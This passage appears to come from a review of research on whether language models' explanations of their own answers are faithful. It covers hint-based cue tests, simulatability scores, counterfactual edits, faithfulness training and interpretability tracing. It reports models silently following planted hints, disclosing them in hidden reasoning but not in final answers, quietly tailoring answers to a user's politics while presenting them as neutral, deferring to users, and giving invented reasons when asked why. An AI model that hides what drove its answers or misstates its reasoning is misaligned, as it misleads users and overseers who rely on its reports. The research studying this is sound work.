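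In *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues accept part of the justification view. They propose that people using AI to make decisions should treat rationales as arguments to evaluate. For example, a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Because the model would make no decision, its text couldn't misreport one, although it could still select the evidence unfairly.

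Their position is harder to apply when the model makes the decision itself. Anyone who acts on the explanation then needs it to be faithful, but they argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations. Many of these tests compare a model's answers to altered inputs, and they rely on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified:

- **Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.** Herrewijnen and colleagues object that even one model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice.
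- **A model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar.** For a language model, removing a comma can be enough to change the answer.
- **Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.** A language model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still label a text as positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling.

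Researchers can largely answer the first two objections by running each input many times and looking for effects larger than those of trivial edits. Other tests also require assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

The third and more serious objection is that a test that changes one feature at a time can wrongly reject reasons that mattered. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that if an answer stays the same without the words an explanation credits, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. But suppose an applicant has high debts and wants a 48-month loan, and the bank's system would refuse the application for either reason alone. Neither halving the debts nor shortening the term would change the decision, so the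 test would reject both reasons. The auditor would have to change both together to see that they mattered.

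## Tests that plant a cue and check whether the rationale mentions it

The auditor in the last example could miss a real reason because changing it alone did not reverse the decision. Cue tests avoid this problem by starting with cases where planting a hint reversed the decision.

### How a cue test works

In *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint and chooses, say, C. It then receives the same question with a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If it gives any answer other than B, the case is excluded because the hint did not work. If it answers B, the case counts as influenced, and a judge, usually another language model, checks whether the rationale acknowledges the professor's opinion. The disclosure rate is the share of influenced cases in which it does.

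Imagine that researchers test two models on 1,000 hinted questions each, with these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that switched to the hinted option | 200 | 20 |
| Switched answers whose rationale mentioned the hint | 80 | 5 |
| Disclosure rate | 40% | 25% |
| Undisclosed switches as a share of all 1,000 questions | 12% | 1.5% |

Model A discloses hints at a higher rate, but its users are eight times as likely to get an answer that a hint changed without their knowing. The disclosure rate shows how far to trust a rationale when a hint has changed the answer. The figure in the last row also depends on how often hints change the model's answers.

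Counting every mention of a hint would be misleading too. Model A might also mention the professor in 400 of the 800 cases where it did not switch, often to disagree. Including those cases would raise its rate from 40% to 48%, but they don't show whether the model discloses a hint that changed its answer.

Some switches to the hinted answer happen by chance. If model B changes its answer to 3% of questions when asked them a second time, and a third of those changes land on the hinted option, then about 10 of the 20 cases counted as influenced had nothing to do with the hint. The rationales in those cases correctly leave the hint out, but the test counts them as failures. Young ran the models at their least random setting, which makes chance switches rarer.

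### The first results

Young credits the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added cues to reasoning problems from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. One cue was a pattern in the position of the correct answers in the worked examples, and another attributed an answer to an authority. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They added hints to exam questions and graduate-level science questions. By Young's account, there were six types of hint:

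- an expert's opinion
- a claim that the model itself had chosen the answer before
- a visual pattern that pointed to one option
- a data tag that contained an answer key
- a description of what an automatic grader would accept
- an answer obtained through unauthorised access

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Rationales that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers could not treat detail as a sign of completeness. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised disclosure a little, but the gains soon levelled off.

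### Tests of newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found 10,276 cases in which the hint influenced the answer. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably disclose the hint more often.

These rates are much higher than those of 2025, but they do not establish that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. However, Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the provider may have updated the model between the studies.

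Disclosure also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was an answer from unauthorised access, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a claim about their own earlier answer. The last two are closest to ordinary conversation, in which people often tell a chatbot what an expert thinks or what it said before.

The rates depend heavily on what counts as a disclosure. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same cases in other ways. A search for telltale phrases put the overall rate at 74.4%, and adding a panel of three language models for the unclear cases raised it to 82.6%. The 69.7% came from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer. For the professor's opinion, the search and panel found disclosure in 97.3% of cases, while Sonnet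 found it in 53.9%. Many rationales apparently mention the professor and then argue for B as if the opinion had made no difference, so readers learn of the hint without learning that it decided the answer. The scoring method also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other.

All of these figures describe the chain of thought, which many products hide or shorten. Young also searched for keywords in the final answers and found an acknowledgement in about 28.6% of them, compared with 87.5% of the chains of thought. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, which may have encouraged brief replies and widened the gap. Still, frequent disclosure in hidden reasoning is not evidence that users will learn about the hint.

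Young's hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and models seem to disclose correct hints less often. A LessWrong post, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely to disclose a hint it had followed when the hint was wrong, and that twenty other models showed the same pattern. There were often few cases with correct hints. For the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, the tester could see only a summary of the reasoning, which might have left out a mention of the hint. Young cites a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

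*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B. Without a hint, the model wrongly answered E to a mathematics question. With a hint that the answer was B, it wrote a tidy derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. The answer was correct and the rationale was plausible, so a student would have had no reason to doubt either. But the student might have concluded that the model could solve such problems without a hint.

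### Preferences in messages and files

People rarely give a model the answer to their own question, but they do reveal a lot about themselves, and assistants can now read their email and files. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models disclose that they have tailored an answer to what they know about the user.

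They wrote requests on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added a cue about the user's preference. Some cues plainly summarized, for example, the user's political views. Others were raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. The cue was worded identically whether it appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's files.

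A chain of thought counted as disclosure only if it expressed a decision to tailor the answer, not if it merely mentioned the cue. All 15 open-weight models met this standard less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also met it less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it.

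OLMo looks worst by this measure, but it seldom followed cues from tools in the first place. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a model followed a cue without disclosing it, as a share of all the cued answers they analysed:

undisclosed adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

The last row of the table above shows undisclosed adoption, which for model A is 0.20 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.12. In all 15 models, undisclosed adoption was higher for cues from tools, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

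Some of these answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence. Each scenario came with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue but still took a side would sometimes match it. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only scenarios on which the same model took no firm position when it saw no cue.

Telling the models to name their sources and explain how each one shaped the answer narrowed the gap between messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without disclosing it. So a person who asks an assistant about the refugee vote may get an answer that reflects their own politics but is presented as a neutral assessment, even if the developer has told the assistant to disclose its sources.

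### False or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that cue tests count incomplete rationales as false, since any short text must leave out most of a model's calculation. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option B and find a good argument for it. That argument could then have helped produce the answer, even if the rationale never mentions the professor's opinion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, likewise found that the internal concepts that drive a model's answer do not always appear in its chain of thought.

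Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result. In three small Llama and Gemma models, at least 80% of the rationales for answers that switched after a hint did not mention the hint. To test whether those rationales had contributed to the answers, they then replaced each one with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. The rationale had affected the answer in those cases, but in most settings most answers stayed the same without it.

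They also separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the rationale. They took a rationale a model had written after seeing the hint, attached it to the original question without the hint, and measured how much more likely the hinted answer became. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the probability rose for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the rationales did not mention the professor. The rationales therefore carried some of the hint's influence.

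Their other argument is that a model that omits the hint once may mention it on another try. They generated up to 128 rationales per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would mention the hint. If *n* rationales lead to the hinted answer and *c* of them mention the hint, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% at 16 attempts, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. For hints in data tags or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference to any of the three.

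This is weaker evidence than it looks. If any rationales mention the hint, sampling more of them raises the chance that at least one will. If 16 of 128 rationales mention it, that chance is about 90% at 16 attempts, but a user who reads one rationale has only a one in eight chance of seeing the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reply that pure chance would produce similar growth for every type of hint. But if models almost never mention data tags, that alone would make the curve for data tags look flat.

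The study has other limits. The language model that judged whether a rationale mentioned the hint found only 31% of the mentions that the researchers found by hand. The researchers repeated some of their tests on rationales that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. Most of the models tested were small, though a shorter set of tests on two larger ones gave broadly similar results.

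Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out a hint does not prove a rationale false, which seems right, though they do not claim that all rationales are faithful. But an incomplete rationale can mislead as badly as a false one, because in a cue test the missing factor is the one that changed the answer. For example, a doctor might ask a model for a second opinion. The model would have chosen diagnosis C, but it switches to B after reading a colleague's guess in the notes, and gives sound medical reasons for B. Even if every sentence of the rationale is true, the doctor may be too confident in B, believing that two independent opinions agree when the model has only repeated the colleague's. Similarly, the US commentary on credit law does not let a lender leave out a principal reason.

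Lack of space also doesn't explain how models respond when asked directly about the missing factor. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, the models named Albert Einstein over 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought, for example that it should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The models usually left him out, and the researchers asked them why.

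With mild reasons like this one, Qwen3-235B gave the inserted reason 70.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35.3% and Qwen3-8B 14.2%. With extreme reasons, such as a hatred of humans, the rates fell to 17.9%, 5.1% and 1.0%. Otherwise the models typically gave unrelated explanations, which were false rather than just incomplete. One was that they had prioritised scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century, a criterion that would not exclude Einstein.

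The averages seem to include answers in which the model still named the item, so the true rates of disclosure may be higher. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which named the item in 44% of its answers when the inserted reason was mild, and much less for Qwen3-8B, which did so in 14%. The experiment is also further from normal use than an ordinary cue test, because the researchers wrote part of the model's reasoning.

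### Disagreement among measures of faithfulness

Cue tests check whether a rationale leaves out something that influenced the answer. Other tests damage the chain of thought to see whether the answer depends on it, or check whether a rationale helps people predict the model's other choices. A rationale can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two measures on explanations that four models gave for commonsense questions. The measures gave opposite results for 48% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

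One common measure may score unfaithful rationales higher than faithful ones. It removes one step at a time from a chain of thought and records how much the probability of the answer changes, on the assumption that the answer depends on steps in a faithful rationale. When Angdembay and colleagues compared its scores with human labels, the faithful rationale in a pair scored higher than the unfaithful one only about 35% of the time. They suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while an invented justification no longer supports the answer. The labels could be wrong, since people cannot reliably judge faithfulness by reading, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. But the measure failed in the same way on rationales that followed planted hints, where the researchers did not need human labels.

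Studies also disagree on whether wrong answers come with less faithful rationales. In the labelled collection, wrong answers made up 39% of the cases but 69% of the unfaithful rationales. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured whether each step depended on earlier text that did not logically support it, and found only weak or inconsistent links with correctness. The cue tests with correct hints suggest the opposite of the labelled collection, since models disclosed hints less often when the hints led them to the right answer.

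These differences affect developers who want to train models to explain themselves better. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do well on one measure at a time and then scored them on the others. Four of the measures alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with filler or rewording it. Training on one of these four improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and in 51 of 72 on logic questions.

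Some goals seemed to conflict. Models trained to change their answers after someone inserted a mistake did worse in 8 of 12 cases on the rewording test, where the answer should stay the same if only the wording changes. The training may have made them too sensitive to any change. Training on a different kind of measure, which removes the knowledge behind a step from the model itself, carried over more consistently, improving scores on the other measures in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions.

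Sun and colleagues left out cue tests because the results depend heavily on how researchers identify a mention. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether a model that improves on the measures they did use would also be more likely to tell a user about the professor's opinion.

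## Tests of whether a rationale predicts the model's other choices

Simulatability tests measure whether a rationale helps an observer predict the model's other answers, so researchers can use them without deciding what counts as a mention. An observer who reads that the model refused an application because of its 48-month term should expect the model to approve the same application with an 18-month term.

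### Normalized simulatability gain

An observer gets many predictions right without any rationale, because similar applications often receive the same answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore have each predictor predict twice. It first sees the original case, the model's answer and the new case, and then it sees the model's explanation as well. They score the improvement as normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

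NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the share of predictions that were wrong without explanations. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27, which means the explanations reduced errors by about 27%. A rise from 0.90 to 0.98 is also eight percentage points, but the gain is 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80 because only 10% of predictions were wrong without explanations.

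An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct. Zero means they didn't help on average, either because they changed nothing or because they spoiled as many predictions as they corrected. A negative value means predictors did better without them. For example, if accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.64, NSG is −0.20.

A rationale can be true without improving the prediction score. In one dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2's rationale was that it had picked an option arbitrarily, only because it had to choose. That may have been true, but nobody can predict an arbitrary choice.

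### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, from the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were then among the leading models. They drew 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. The tasks were to predict whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, a breast cancer would return, an employee would soon leave, a person earned more than $50,000, or a bank customer would open a deposit, and to choose whom a self-driving car should spare.

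For the car dilemmas, the researchers kept the same kinds of characters and changed who was in each group. Elsewhere, both cases in a pair came from the dataset and differed in at most two features. Earlier methods changed one feature at a time, which sometimes produced implausible people, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. Changing two features together can also reveal reasons that changing one would miss, as with the applicant whose debts and repayment period were each enough for a refusal.

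Five language models tried to predict the tested model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Qwen 3 32B, for instance, was right about only 34% of the employees, but its explanations could still be a good guide to its answer about the next employee.

Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%). The table gives the results for six of them.

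| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG | Cases where every predictor was wrong despite the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
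| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Larger Qwen models explained themselves better than smaller ones, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models.

NSG also differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. It was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the car dilemmas, where all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models scored below zero. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the car dilemmas, so a reader who ignored its explanations would have predicted its choices better.

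### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases. The label is a little too strong, because some cases may have been hard to predict anyway, and they do not report how often all five would have been wrong without the explanation.

Some models also answer inconsistently, which no explanation of a single answer can fix. The researchers estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to every question would reach an NSG of 78%, compared with 36% for its explanations. Inconsistency therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

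The dilemma with the swapped sexes, described earlier, is one of the misleading cases. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choices as GPT-5.2. Claude first kept the car on course, and its explanation was that a car should not actively target people. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Both models spared the women both times, and neither model's explanation mentioned sex. The researchers picked this case as an illustration and ran each version once, so it does not show how often sex determines the models' choices in such dilemmas.

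In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in a management job earned more than $50,000, giving her occupation as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age, hours and education. The explanation discussed the pay gap between men and women but not race or marital status. Because race and marital status both changed, this pair can't show which of them mattered.

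In the income data as a whole, misleading explanations were about equally common whether or not the two people differed in a sensitive characteristic (race, sex or age). They were more common when the people differed in education or occupation, and in the cancer data they were 1.83 times as common when the patients differed in radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mostly struggle to describe how they use relevant features, rather than hiding their biases.

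### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one written by a model that knows nothing about how the answer was produced. The earlier comparison with outside explanations gives an idea of how much self-knowledge adds.

In one pair, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her very short time at the company, and Sonnet's focused on her low salary in an entry-level job. The second employee had been there longer and had a higher degree, but earned the same. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly guessed each model's second prediction when given that model's explanation, and all five were wrong when given the other model's.

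Across the five model families, a model's own explanations gave an NSG 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by models from other families. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. Roughly nine tenths of the gain remained when a model from another family wrote the explanation.

Part of that shared gain comes from correcting a common error by the predictors. Without explanations, they too often predicted that a small change in the case would change the answer. Qwen3-32B, as a predictor, made this error in 38.8% of the cases where the tested model had kept its answer, and explanations reduced this to 20.4%. An outside model's reasons for the same answer could similarly reduce this error without describing how the tested model decided.

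### Predictors that are models

The size of the gain also depends on which model makes the predictions. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9% (an NSG of 34%), but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2% (an NSG of 23%). The ranking of models by how well they explained themselves was largely the same across predictors, so it is more reliable than any single figure.

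Predictors can also do well without using the explanations much. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels that text classifiers would assign. The classifiers were wrong in half of the test cases, so always choosing the correct label would have scored 50%. Predictors given only the task and the label names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes. Adding explanations, including written rationales, changed few predictions.

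Even the quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference to the predictors' scores. For a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another linked it to "professor" and "scholarship". The predictors scored 71.2% with either explanation.

Hiding the label names created a different problem. The best-scoring explanation then only revealed that, for example, "Class_0" meant "surgeon", which doesn't explain how the classifier decides. Mayne and colleagues subtract the score predictors get without explanations, to exclude what the predictors already knew. But the gain could still be small because a predictor did not use a good explanation, or large because the explanation contained information about the task.

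If a model can use a rationale to predict choices correctly, the rationale contains useful information, but a loan applicant might not find it. People may read less carefully than a model, know less about credit, or believe a reason because it sounds familiar. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both human readers and models as predictors.

The cases may also have made prediction easier. Except for the car dilemmas, each case was a list of about ten features, so a model had few reasons to choose from. *Would this change your answer?* instead started from real requests to chatbots. In one, Gemma 3 27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a short piece of code could produce. After the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. A model that explains itself usefully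 when the possible causes are listed might do worse when the cause could be any word in a long message.

### Explanations in the form of an edit

A model can also explain its answer with a counterfactual, such as the bank's statement that it would have approved the loan over 18 months. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this for their own decisions. Ten Llama and Qwen models first classified a text, for example labelling a film review positive or negative. Each then edited the text as little as possible to change its own answer, and classified the edited version. The explanation counted as faithful if the answer changed.

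With a plain prompt, the smallest Llama model changed its own answer on 3% of film reviews, and the largest did so on 82%.

The researchers also compared prompts. One had the model list the words behind its answer and then change only words from that list. This prompt kept the edits closest to the evidence people had marked in each text in 15 of 20 comparisons. But its explanations were less faithful in 13 of the 20, where its edits changed the answer less often than those from a prompt that simply kept the model's first answer in the conversation. For Qwen 2.5 32B on film reviews, 60% of edits fell on human-marked evidence with the word list and 48% with the conversation prompt, while the edits changed the answer 82% and 94% of the time, respectively.

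This result is weaker than it appears. The word list did better than the plain prompt in 11 of 20 comparisons, so it did not consistently reduce faithfulness. The list also restricted what the model could edit, and some edits may have failed because they were too small, even if the listed words did matter.

The test is also lenient because a model can pass it with edits that would change almost any competent classifier's answer, such as replacing "dull" with "engaging" throughout a review. Passing this way shows that the model can interpret film reviews, but reveals little about how its decisions differ from those of other models.

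### Quoted evidence and written reasons

Researchers can also measure which parts of an input affect an answer and put the result into words, without asking the model for its reasons. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared such feature attributions with written rationales. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to a second question on the same passage. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

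| Explanation given to the predictor | Change in correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted | +16.9 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +3.2 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten by another model | +1.7 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 |

Quoting the evidence bluntly helped far more than rewriting it in fluent prose. A developer who has a language model turn measurements into smooth prose may therefore make them much less useful.

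The large gain from reasoning is harder to interpret, because the predictor's instructions did not include the passage. For one question, about when an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, the predictor guessed 1890 without the model's reasoning. With the reasoning, it learned that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and it correctly expected the model to say that there was no answer. Anyone with the passage would already have had that information.

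A randomly chosen sentence improved predictions by only 4.5 points, so it mattered that the quoted sentence was the influential one. But Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average, so most of its value apparently came from information about the task rather than about Llama.

Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen 3, whose final explanations were more useful than its chains of thought. Those chains averaged 722 words, while the reasoning in Hong and Roth's study averaged just over 30. Predictors may find the relevant reason more easily in a short text, whether that text comes before or after the answer.

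### Training reasoning to predict behaviour

If predictions can measure faithfulness, developers can also use them as a training goal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this first with cues such as a professor's opinion:

1. The model answers a question with the cue and again without it.
2. A second model reads the cued question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
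3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it, with up to ten attempts to make the prediction come out right.
4. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely, and the cycle repeats.

The model can keep following the professor as long as its reasoning makes this clear. It is also penalized if it attributes its answer to a cue that had no effect.

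Accuracy would be a poor score for this task. If cues change 20% of answers, a predictor that labels every answer uninfluenced is right 80% of the time. Hase and Potts multiply the share of influenced answers that the predictor labels correctly by the share of uninfluenced answers that it labels correctly, then take the square root, which gives that same predictor a score of zero.

Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the predictor spotted 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to cues not included in the training. For another model, Qwen3-235B, training raised the score by 36 points, while only describing the test to the model raised it by 11.

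In one example, a user asked whether it was a big deal that a woman ate a doughnut her husband was saving, and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's view, argued that the offence was minor, and answered no. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's perspective, and still answered no. The answer was just as deferential, but a reader could now see why the model gave it.

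The method worked much less well on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. Predictions improved by about two points, and the reasoning itself became more informative on only two of four sets of questions. On the other two, the model's answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning. There was no improvement on a fifth set, which tested general knowledge. Training on cues did not help with ordinary variations, or vice versa.

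Training also helped little with hints against an option. It raised Qwen3-235B's score only from 53% to 57% for hints such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect, but from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option. A bank that trained its model to report the influence of one kind of information could not assume that it would report the influence of another.

Training can produce very high scores on a narrow question. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model so that its stated principles matched its refusals of harmful requests, and NSG rose from −0.09 to 0.81. The method can change either the explanations or the behaviour to make them match. Similarly, a bank could change how it decides later applications to match a false letter, but the letter would still be false for the applicant who first received it.

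### Why a good average does not certify one rationale

GPT-5.2's explanations raised predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%. If a bank's refusal letters were equally informative, almost 18% of predictions would still be wrong, and an applicant would have only one letter to base a prediction on.

The average also combines rationales that improve predictions with others that make them worse. When Hong and Roth gave the predictor Llama's reasoning, 332 predictions improved, 43 got worse and 829 stayed the same. The model's stated confidence offers some guidance about which explanations to trust. According to Mayne and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's explanations improved predictions by an average of 16.8 points when it reported high confidence and 8.9 points when it reported medium confidence, though individual explanations may differ from these averages.

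A false letter can even pass the test. The applicant was told that debts were the reason for the refusal, but the 48-month term had decided the case. If the comparison case differs only in age and occupation, a reader of the letter will correctly predict another refusal. If it has both lower debts and a shorter term, the reader will correctly predict approval, but for the wrong reason. Real applications often differ in both debts and term, because people who borrow less may also repay sooner. The test would reveal the error only with a case that changes the debts alone or the term alone.

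No short rationale can cover every possible change to a question. Hase and Potts ran a version of their training in which the cue appeared only in the second question, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue would affect its answer. The model could only guess which of the six cues to discuss, and its reasoning didn't help when it guessed wrong.

Checking the applicant's letter therefore means rerunning that application with the debts changed, with the term changed, and with both changed, and repeating each version because the model's answers can vary. *Would this change your answer?* automated this kind of test, using 5 to 15 edits for each behaviour it investigated, at about $1 to $2 per investigation.

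## Comparing rationales with what happens inside the model

Rerunning a loan application with some facts changed can reveal which facts affected the decision, but not always how the model used them. Suppose a model adds two numbers correctly and explains that it carried the one. A reader who believes this will expect correct answers to other sums, and will be right as long as the model keeps adding correctly. The explanation could still be false, because other methods produce the same totals. To find out which method the model used, researchers have to examine the calculation inside the model.

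### Tracing and altering a calculation

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers before producing the next word. Reading activations one at a time reveals little, because a single unit in the model usually serves several unrelated purposes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a partial substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The substitute approximates the original's activations with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which might all mention Texas, for example. They then work backwards from an answer to produce an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features contributed to the answer and which earlier features contributed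 to those.

When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. But the graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model partway through the calculation and activated ones for California. The model then answered Sacramento, although the question still mentioned Dallas. This kind of experiment can test a claim about a single step because it changes only that step, rather than the input as a counterfactual does.

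### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model estimated the total and found the last digit along parallel routes. For the estimate, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. For the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

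The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. Because the wording of this conversation might have led the model to use another method, they had traced the answer here too, and they found the same features.

The answer is correct, and anyone can check the working, but the model apparently did not follow all of it. It combined the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5 but estimated the rest of the total instead of carrying a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process. This fits the argument that training rewards explanations for resembling what people write.

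The last-digit route also affects answers outside arithmetic exercises. The same features helped the model predict the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. When the researchers replaced them with features for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

A single addition problem is not enough to estimate how often models' explanations misdescribe their methods. The example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was released in October 2024. The researchers had asked for a one-word answer, so the explanation was post-hoc. A model that writes out the column addition before answering may actually use it. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to trace a representative sample of explanations,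 which is difficult with a method that fails on most prompts.

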